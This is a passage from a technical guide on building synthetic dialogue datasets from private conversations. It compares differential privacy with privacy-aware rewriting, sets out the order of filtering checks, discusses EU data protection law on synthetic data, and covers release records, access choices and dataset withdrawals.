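| Access to the model | Parameters | Token probabilities | Generated text only |
| Private records needed | Preferably over 10,000 | About 40 per short text | Can work with under 1,000 |
| Amount of output | Unlimited | Very small | Usually no more texts than private records |
| Main computing cost | Slow training | Running every prompt for each token | Several rounds of rewriting |

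Private selection works with commercial models and suits strict values of ε, but it can only choose among text the public model can already generate. Liu and colleagues report that on the fictional creatures, a model trained on its output did no better than guessing. Someone also has to describe the private conversations well enough to start the process, which is hard if nobody may read them. *DP-RFT* (2026) tries to overcome the public model's limits by using noisy votes as a reward to train the generator, which still has no access to the private text.

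*Struct-Bench* (Wang, Reis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few tests of DP methods on real conversations. Its data include 3,000 chats between people and ChatGPT, with a whole chat as the protected unit. It checks whether the output keeps the right format, with labelled speakers taking turns, and whether its content resembles the originals. None of the leading methods reliably kept the structure without losing meaning. The researchers then adapted private selection to follow the format and reached nearly 100% compliance, so some of the damage can be repaired.

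### What differential privacy does not cover

Differential privacy (DP) protects what is particular to one record, so a secret that several people mention gets less protection. If five relatives each discuss a boy's illness in their own sessions, a guarantee of ε = 1 per person can weaken to ε = 5 for the illness. DP also allows general conclusions. If the dialogues show that most people in a certain job seek help for overwork, an employer learns something about a woman in that job whether or not her conversation was in the source data.

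The guarantee does not cover anything the public model memorised in its original training, such as a client's forum posts, because noise added during fine-tuning cannot remove it. Training a model with DP from the start would address this. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, this way with an ε of 2, but Ramesh and colleagues found it less factually accurate than Gemma models trained without DP.

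Software errors can also invalidate the privacy guarantee. *How to DP-fy Your Data* cites a review that found such errors in several versions of a complicated method for generating private data. Even routine packing of short texts together for training can change what counts as one record. The guide therefore recommends testing for leaks with canaries even when a method has a mathematical proof of privacy.

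### Changing the text instead of the training

Zhao and colleagues compared DP-SGD with methods that alter the source text. They created 5,000 patient records with Synthea, a program that simulates patients, and added 100 canaries, each ending with an invented medicine such as "Mabsartinib". One group of 20 appeared once each, and canaries in the other groups appeared 4, 16, 32 or 64 times each. They then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and gpt-oss-20b, on different versions of the records. For privacy-aware rewriting, a language model had to find any details unusual enough to identify a patient and replace them with plausible fictional ones. For plain rewriting, it had to preserve every medical fact.

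To measure leakage, they gave each trained model a canary up to the planted name and ranked that name by probability among 6,301 invented names:

exposure = log₂(6,301) − log₂(rank)

A name in first place scores 12.6, and random ranks average about 1.4.

| Method | Qwen: exposure | Qwen: ranked first | gpt-oss: exposure | gpt-oss: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.5 | 0% | 1.4 | 0% |
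| Direct fine-tuning | 12.2 | 86% | 11.0 | 73% |
| PII scrubbing | 12.2 | 87% | 10.8 | 68% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 1.7 | 0% | 1.6 | 0% |
| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.9 | 12% | 4.5 | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | 5% | 1.7 | 1% |
| Plain rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 7.9 | 30% | 4.9 | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.9 | 24% | 4.0 | 6% |

Scrubbing made almost no difference because the software looked for identifiers such as names, addresses and account numbers, and left the medicine and the long list of diagnoses in place. Someone who knew the rest of a patient's record could still get the model to supply the missing drug. Scrubbing would also miss a rare diagnosis or an unusual family story in a dialogue.

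After direct fine-tuning, Qwen produced a planted name 16% of the time if it had seen the canary once and 99% of the time if it had seen it 64 times. With DP-SGD, the chance stayed below one in 100 billion however often it had seen the canary. For the repeated canaries, this is much stronger protection than DP-SGD formally guarantees. If ε is 8 for one record, it can be as high as 512 for 64 copies, which is too large to guarantee meaningful privacy.

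Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 protected most canaries about as well. Among the 20 canaries that appeared 16 times, Qwen produced one name 0.5% of the time, while the next most likely name had a probability of about one in 100 billion. An average over such a group is a poor measure of the risk to the one patient whose detail the rewriter missed.

Models trained with DP-SGD were worse at predicting unseen records than most of the others, whereas privacy-aware rewriting came close to direct fine-tuning. But rewriting takes extra computing because every record has to pass through a language model, and using GPT-5.5 means sending the private records to an outside company. A small local model keeps the records in-house but protects privacy less, as the last row of the table shows. It can also introduce errors, as when Qwen3.5-4B turned an intrauterine contraceptive into an "Oral Hormonal System".

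All these figures describe models trained on the text, so they don't measure the risk of publishing the text itself. If plain rewriting leaves in a name or address, anyone who reads the published text can see it, however rarely a trained model repeats it. In the contraceptive example, GPT-5.5's privacy-aware version replaced the patient's name, address and age and removed the planted drug, but it still described a woman with heart disease, a miscarriage, COVID pneumonia and past legal trouble, and a relative might recognise her from those details.

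An LLM judge may help dataset makers compare rewriting methods before release. GPT-5.6 Sol's privacy ratings closely tracked measured leakage (rank correlation 0.89), but its quality ratings were misleading, because models trained on the rewrites it preferred tended to be less capable (−0.64).

In a dialogue, unlike in these lists of diagnoses and medicines, a patient may name a rare drug in one turn and call it "the trial pill" in another. A rewriter would have to catch both mentions, and nobody has yet shown how often one would do so.

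### Private Seeds

Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, combine rewriting with a DP step. They tested their method on medical abstracts and on Reddit posts about poverty, which contain many personal disclosures. It works as follows:

1. Software masks details such as telephone numbers in a private post.
2. A summarising model writes several more abstract versions of the post, and the software keeps five that match its meaning and mood.
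3. The software scores each version from 0 to 1 for similarity to the post, adds noise to the scores and picks the highest.
4. A language model expands the chosen version into a new post and then rephrases it.
5. Filters remove outputs that are too close to the private posts or too easy for a trained model to predict, and mask any remaining personal details they find.

The proof covers only the choice in step 3. All five versions summarise the same person's post, so if they all mention that she lost her home after a divorce, the noise added to that choice cannot hide it. The filters in step 5 also use the private posts without adding noise. Therefore, ε does not limit what the finished dataset reveals about her.

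This makes the comparison with DP-SGD misleading, since the two methods give very different guarantees at the same ε. On the Reddit posts, with the small model DistilGPT2 generating the text, a model trained on the output of Ma and Rajtmajer's method predicted the next word correctly 34% to 36% of the time for ε between 1 and 4, about the same as without noise. With DP-SGD, accuracy fell to about 5%. But the noise in Private Seeds had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4.8 on scores that range only from 0 to 1, so the choice among the five versions was close to random. Accuracy could stay the same because any of the five versions was good enough to train on.

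Ma and Rajtmajer also ran a PII detector on 1,000 outputs from each model they tested, with the DP noise turned off. Between 0.5% and 1.2% of the outputs contained at least one detectable personal detail. They treat this rate as a proxy for leakage because the detector cannot distinguish invented names from real ones. The rate may therefore overstate the number of copied names, but it also misses recognisable stories that contain no names. They warn that someone could combine rare details from many outputs to profile a person, but they did not test this.

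### A guarantee or better text

The best argument for a formal guarantee is that nobody can recall a published dataset. An attack invented in five years will work on copies downloaded today, and tests on canaries cover only the attacks that researchers have thought of. Supporters of rewriting can answer that the usual guarantees are too weak to settle the matter. With an ε of 8, the employer's estimate could in theory rise from 10% to 99.7%. DP-SGD is convincing at that level because its measured leakage is low, which is the same kind of evidence that supports rewriting.

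The evidence still favours DP-SGD on privacy. DP-SGD automatically limits every record's influence on the model, while a rewriter has to notice each revealing detail and will sometimes fail. Rewriting produces better dialogues, though, and DP-SGD is hardly an option when the source has only a few hundred conversations.

Whether differential privacy (DP) is suitable depends on whether the makers want typical conversations or versions of particular ones. DP hides each person's contribution by blending it with many others, but a rewritten conversation has only one source. Enough noise to hide that source would also destroy most of the conversation's useful content. Makers who need one new dialogue for each real one must therefore rely on empirical evidence that the new dialogues don't leak private information. Those who need only realistic examples of how clients and counsellors talk can use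 DP if they have enough data and can tolerate or correct the factual errors.

They can also use both methods. The DP guarantee still holds if a language model rewrites each conversation separately before DP-SGD begins. The rewriting may also remove secrets that recur in several people's conversations, which DP protects least. Zhao and colleagues tested the two methods only as alternatives, so it is not known how much combining them would reduce quality.

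## Deciding whether and how to release the dataset

Fixing one problem in a dialogue can create another, so dataset makers must order their checks to catch new problems. They also need to determine whether data protection law applies to the finished dataset, and decide what to publish about it and who should have access.

### How one check can undo another

Suppose an Irish health helpline wants to train software to recognise callers in danger, so it has a language model rewrite its real calls as new dialogues. In one, a caller named Noor ("with two Os") lives in Bray, takes lithium for bipolar disorder and has been taking ibuprofen for her back. That evening she counted out her tablets and thought about swallowing them all. The nurse warns her that ibuprofen can make lithium build up in the blood, asks whether she is safe now, and stays on the line until her sister arrives from Dublin, half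 an hour away.

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Software changes "Noor" to "Emma" | Emma spells her name with two Os |
| Software changes "Bray" to "Killarney" | The sister who is about to arrive lives hours away |
| A privacy rewrite changes lithium to sertraline, a more common drug | The nurse's warning is wrong, because the main risk of taking ibuprofen with sertraline is bleeding |
| A harm filter discards every mention of suicide | The dataset loses the kind of call it was made for |

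The warning is true only of lithium, so replacing "lithium" with another drug in every turn would make the warning false. The team could instead keep the drug and change details that have no medical role, such as Noor's job or age.

Some datasets pair each dialogue with a structured record that serves as the answer key. Stolte and Fetzer published records with 401 of their consultations. If an edit changes the drug only in the dialogue, a model that reads the dialogue correctly will be marked wrong. Deleting a sentence can also leave the record out of step with the dialogue. Stolte and Fetzer's form distinguishes topics that never come up from topics that come up without a clear answer. If the team deletes the only mention of an earlier HIV test, the record has to change to "not discussed", or a model trained on the pair will learn to fill in fields without evidence. Changes of location can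 cause a mismatch within the dialogue itself. Half of the varied consultations use a regional dialect, so a patient moved from Berlin to Munich could still speak like a Berliner.

### An order for the checks

If every check only discarded dialogues, cost would largely settle the order. Suppose check A costs a per dialogue and discards a share r, while check B costs b and discards a share s. Running A first costs a + (1 − r) × b per dialogue, and running B first costs b + (1 − s) × a. A should therefore go first if

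a ÷ r < b ÷ s

A guard model that costs 0.01 cents per dialogue checked and discards 1% of dialogues works out to one cent per dialogue discarded. A hallucination judge that costs 0.4 cents per dialogue checked and discards 5% works out to eight cents, so the guard model should run first.

Edits complicate this, because a check that ran before an edit describes text that no longer exists. A sensible order is:

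1. Before generating anything, clean the seed data and set aside the held-out records that a leakage test needs.
2. Discard broken and duplicate dialogues.
3. Make the privacy edits, and change any accompanying records to match.
4. Run the harm filter, and have people decide about flagged dialogues that the dataset may need, such as Noor's.
5. Check for contradictions and false statements, and repair or discard the dialogues that fail.
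6. Count groups and topics, test for leakage and review a random sample, all on the version intended for release.

Privacy edits come early partly because later steps may send text to an outside company's model or to human reviewers. A leakage test is worth running before the edits as well as at the end, because replacing telephone numbers hides evidence that the generator copied them. The final test measures what a reader of the published version could find.

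The hallucination check in step 5 must use the edited record as its reference. If it used the original call, it would flag every privacy edit as a hallucination, and an automatic repair might put the real details back. A privacy rewriter would then remove them again. Limiting the number of rounds and then having a person decide prevents this loop.

| Later change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Someone rewrites a turn | Search for personal details, harm filter and contradiction check, on the whole dialogue |
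| Software changes a name, place or date | Contradiction check on the dialogue and its record |
| The team removes many dialogues | Counts of groups and topics |
| The team changes a filter or threshold | That filter on every dialogue, then a new review sample |

### When generated text is personal data

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone could pick them out by means reasonably likely to be used, given considerations such as cost, time and available technology. Information that never related to an identifiable person is anonymous, and the GDPR does not cover it. The GDPR therefore does not normally apply to a conversation between two invented people, unless the generator included a real person's details.

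The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators should not assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining it through prompts, is insignificant for every person in the training data. The opinion concerns models, but a generated dataset is a large collection of a model's answers to prompts, so it may contain such personal data. The EDPB also recognises that personal data from a model can be inaccurate, so a false story about an identifiable person is not automatically exempt from data protection law.

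Whether text counts as personal data can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU decided a case about comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) says such data need not be treated as personal "in all cases and for every person", because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the court held that the agency's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on the agency's own position when it collected the comments, not on Deloitte's. It also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it.

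The rewritten calls could therefore be personal data for the helpline but anonymous for a distant researcher. If they are personal data for the helpline, the recipients' inability to identify anyone would not excuse it from telling callers about those recipients.

### The regulators' draft test

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July, set out three criteria in more detail. Data that meets all of them is anonymous, and data that fails one needs further analysis:

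- No Record Isolation: no unique combination of details relates to a single person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can learn something specific about a person that depends on that person's data and could affect their rights or interests.

The draft names synthetic data as a possible source of such inferences. One way to test for them is to compare output generated with and without one person's records, as differential privacy does. If an inference about that person succeeds only when their records are included, the output relates to that person.

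A public release makes the test harder to pass. The draft lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people who might identify someone. These people often know a lot about that person but have limited access to the data, and publication removes that limit. Noor's sister could recognise the call without any technical skill. The protection also has to work for everyone in the source, so one recognisable caller can make the whole dataset personal data unless the makers treat that caller's dialogue separately.

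However, inferring information counts as identification only if the attacker can tell which results are right. The draft gives the example of someone who infers the salaries of all the employees in an organisation, but cannot tell which one of the figures is reliable. By the same reasoning, a stranger might not be able to pick out a real story among invented ones, though a relative could.

The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation are not final. The public consultation on the draft was open until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

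### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not become personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. Stalla-Bourdillon (2026), in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, describes this as the Commission's own interpretation of the court's judgment.

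The member states disagreed. Their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October, keeps the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations on a final text could start only after the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May on a separate part of the package, which covers AI rules, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). That agreement did not change the GDPR.

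Dataset makers should therefore work with the current definition of personal data. Under that definition, not every coded or synthetic dataset is personal data for everyone, because the court's ruling still applies.

### The disagreement over synthetic data

Vibeke Binz Vallevik and Serena Elizabeth Marshall, researchers at the risk-management company DNV, think synthetic data made from personal data can very often count as anonymous. In *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an April 2026 SYNTHIA interview, they argue that the data needs to be "anonymous enough" rather than perfectly anonymous, which they would judge by an attacker's opportunity, motivation and effort. They also warn that legal uncertainty makes healthcare institutions hesitant to share useful data.

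The EDPB also accepts a small remaining risk, but its draft cautions against relying on a lack of motivation to identify people. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident. The draft does allow makers to weigh the value of an identification against its cost, so the two positions are closer than this caution suggests.

The DNV approach works best when the makers know who will receive the data. A hospital can reasonably judge what a research partner would want and what it could find out. The recipients of an open download might include a caller's employer or former husband, and the makers cannot assess the motives of people they don't know about. The kind of data matters too, because a rewritten call can preserve a whole story that a relative might recognise, while an artificial table of ages and blood pressures contains little they would recognise.

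### The 99.7% figure

*Building Responsible, Emotion-Driven Synthetic Dialogue Datasets* describes 50,470 dialogues that GPT-4 wrote for varied personas. Its abstract reports "99.7% safety compliance" after "multi-stage safety validation". If that figure is a share of dialogues, about 151 failed (126 to 177, allowing for rounding).

The abstract doesn't identify what judged the dialogues' compliance or which policy was applied. A word list would pass dialogues such as Carl's, which a language model with a detailed policy might reject. GPT-4 may also have judged its own dialogues. The check for "compliance" could have covered only abusive language, or dangerous advice as well.

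The abstract gives no error rate either. A judge that flags only 0.3% of dialogues cannot have many false positives, but it may have many false negatives. If all 151 flags were correct, the number of harmful dialogues would depend on the share that the judge caught:

| Share caught | Harmful dialogues in total | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 168 | 17 |
| 50% | 302 | 151 |
| 20% | 755 | 604 |

It is also unclear from the abstract whether the makers removed the dialogues that failed the check. If they left them in, the dataset contains about 151 of them. If they removed them and 50,470 is the number that remained, they started this step with about 50,622, and the 99.7% pass rate describes that larger, unreleased set. The release would still contain the problem dialogues that the check missed.

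The abstract's "12.4% redundancy removed" is also ambiguous, because 50,470 could be the count before or after removal. If it is the count after, the makers discarded about 7,100 near-duplicates. If it is the count before, only about 44,200 dialogues remain.

The 99.7% figure is still plausible, since the later audit of SODA also found very little antisocial content. But a statement like this invented one would be more useful to readers: "A named guard model flagged 152 of 50,622 dialogues under the attached policy, and we removed them. Two people read 1,000 of the rest and found none harmful." By the 3/n rule, up to about 150 harmful dialogues could remain, assuming the reviewers missed nothing.

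### What a release record should state

Many dataset makers publish a dataset card, a page describing the data and how they made it. The quality scores on a card may have little to do with safety. For *AFA* (2026), GPT-4o rated 300 dialogue samples from a set of 58,289 question-response pairs on relevance, coherence, fluency and helpfulness. The average scores were high (4.21 to 4.99 out of 5), but none of the four scales covers factual accuracy, harm or privacy.

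*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes its human review in more detail. Three annotators judged whether sampled dialogues were plausible as real conversations, not whether they were harmful. The paper reports the number of dialogues they read and the results separately for an early trial batch, a batch made just before large-scale generation, and each final part of the dataset. Unanimous agreement rose from 81% in the trial batch to between 91% and 93% in the final parts.

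A full release record would cover at least these points, most of which some dataset makers already report:

| Item | What to state | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Exact version, fixed instructions and settings | Baiamonte and colleagues name Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct-2503 |
| Seed data | Source, permission and cleaning | Stolte and Fetzer used fictional records and no patient data |
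| Filters | Name, version, policy and threshold | SODA's makers removed dialogues with a Rewire score above 0.5 |
| Removal counts | Number of dialogues before and after each filter | SODA's makers give a percentage for nearly every filter |
| Review sample | Size, selection, reviewers, question and faults found | *SaFeR-Steer* reports 100 to 500 dialogues per batch |
| Leakage tests | Method, comparison group and result | *Beyond Mode Collapse* compares near-copy rates with held-out real conversations |
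| Known failures | Remaining faults and unsuitable uses | Stolte and Fetzer warn of biases inherited from the generator |

Even a fairly open paper can leave safety checks unreported. Stolte and Fetzer name their models, print parts of their prompts and have published their software. A counsellor at Frankfurt's public health office found the conversations realistic. But the paper reports no harm filter, removal counts or leakage test. These omissions may be justified, because a filter for sexual content would delete much of a sexual-health dataset, and invented patients have no source records to test against. Users could tell whether the makers had considered the risks if the paper explained each omission in a sentence.

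Safety scores for each dialogue are more useful than a single total. The *Gretel Synthetic Safety Alignment Dataset*, listed in the Registry of Open Data on AWS, contains 8,361 sets of a prompt, a response and a safe response. Each set comes with safety scores, the judge's reasoning and an estimated probability of harm, so users can apply a stricter threshold or look for cases where the judge was wrong.

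The EDPB's draft guidelines also call for records of the anonymisation process and its tests, and they tell organisations not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people can still be identified. But a release record can reveal too much, because knowing how someone disguised the data can help an attacker. The helpline should publish the number of names it replaced, for example, but not a list of the old and new names.

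### Choosing who gets access

| Choice | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Invented speakers and low-risk subjects | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Gated access | Sensitive data with a clear research use | Approved users can leak copies, and some good applicants may be refused |
| Partial release | Data with a risky part that the makers can separate | What remains may still identify someone |
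| Withholding | Recognisable private stories | Outsiders cannot use or check the data |

Harmful content does not always rule out open release. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a research competition that used earlier dialogue datasets with a lot of offensive language. In one, annotators had marked 40% of about 79,000 utterances as offensive. Detailed instructions for causing harm are a stronger reason to restrict access than rude remarks, which give an attacker little new ability.

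LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, is a gated dataset, so users have to accept a licence that forbids attempts to identify people and allows the hosts to demand the deletion of copies. Such terms can discourage misuse and make a later recall easier. But the EDPB's draft treats contracts only as a supplement to technical protection, because people can change or ignore them. A stronger form of gating would let researchers analyse the dialogues on the helpline's computers without downloading them.

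Stolte and Fetzer published the text of their 452 consultations but withheld the audio, because the people who recorded it had not agreed to its distribution. They also withheld artificial speech based on those people's voices, since it sounded almost identical to them. Users can recreate the speech from the published text with their own voices, so they lose relatively little.

The helpline cannot separate the risky part so easily, because the risk is in the stories. Each dialogue is a rewrite of a real call, so gated access is the most the helpline should consider, and it should withhold any dialogue that a relative would recognise. If it had invented Noor and the other callers, it could reasonably publish the dialogues after the usual checks. Another option is to write new dialogues from general descriptions of crisis calls and publish those.

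### Corrections and withdrawals

Dataset makers sometimes discover a serious fault only after release. In December 2023 the German nonprofit LAION withdrew LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of online images, after Stanford researchers found that some led to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024 LAION released a corrected version without 2,236 of the links. People still had copies of the first version, so LAION advised them to delete anything in it that was missing from the new one.

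Dialogue datasets spread in the same way. The competition organisers converted ProsocialDialog and other datasets to a shared format and added them to their own collection. Baiamonte and colleagues built part of their multilingual collection from AdvBench, an older set of harmful prompts. An entry removed from an original dataset remains in these derived collections until someone removes it there too. Withdrawing data also doesn't change models already trained on it.

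Corrections are easier to pass on if each dialogue has a permanent identifier and the dataset has a version number and a list of changes. But when dialogues are deleted for privacy reasons, anyone with an old copy can find the real people in them by checking a public list of deletions or comparing the two versions. The makers can make this harder by replacing many harmless dialogues at the same time, though the new version will then be less comparable with the old one. If access is gated, they can instead write to each recipient privately and ask them to confirm that they have deleted the old copy.

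A dataset's legal status can also change even if nobody alters the data. Under the EDPB's draft, anonymous data becomes personal data again if new technology or newly available information makes identification realistic. Anyone still using an old copy could then have duties under the GDPR without knowing it. This is another reason for dataset makers to keep a way to contact people who downloaded their data.
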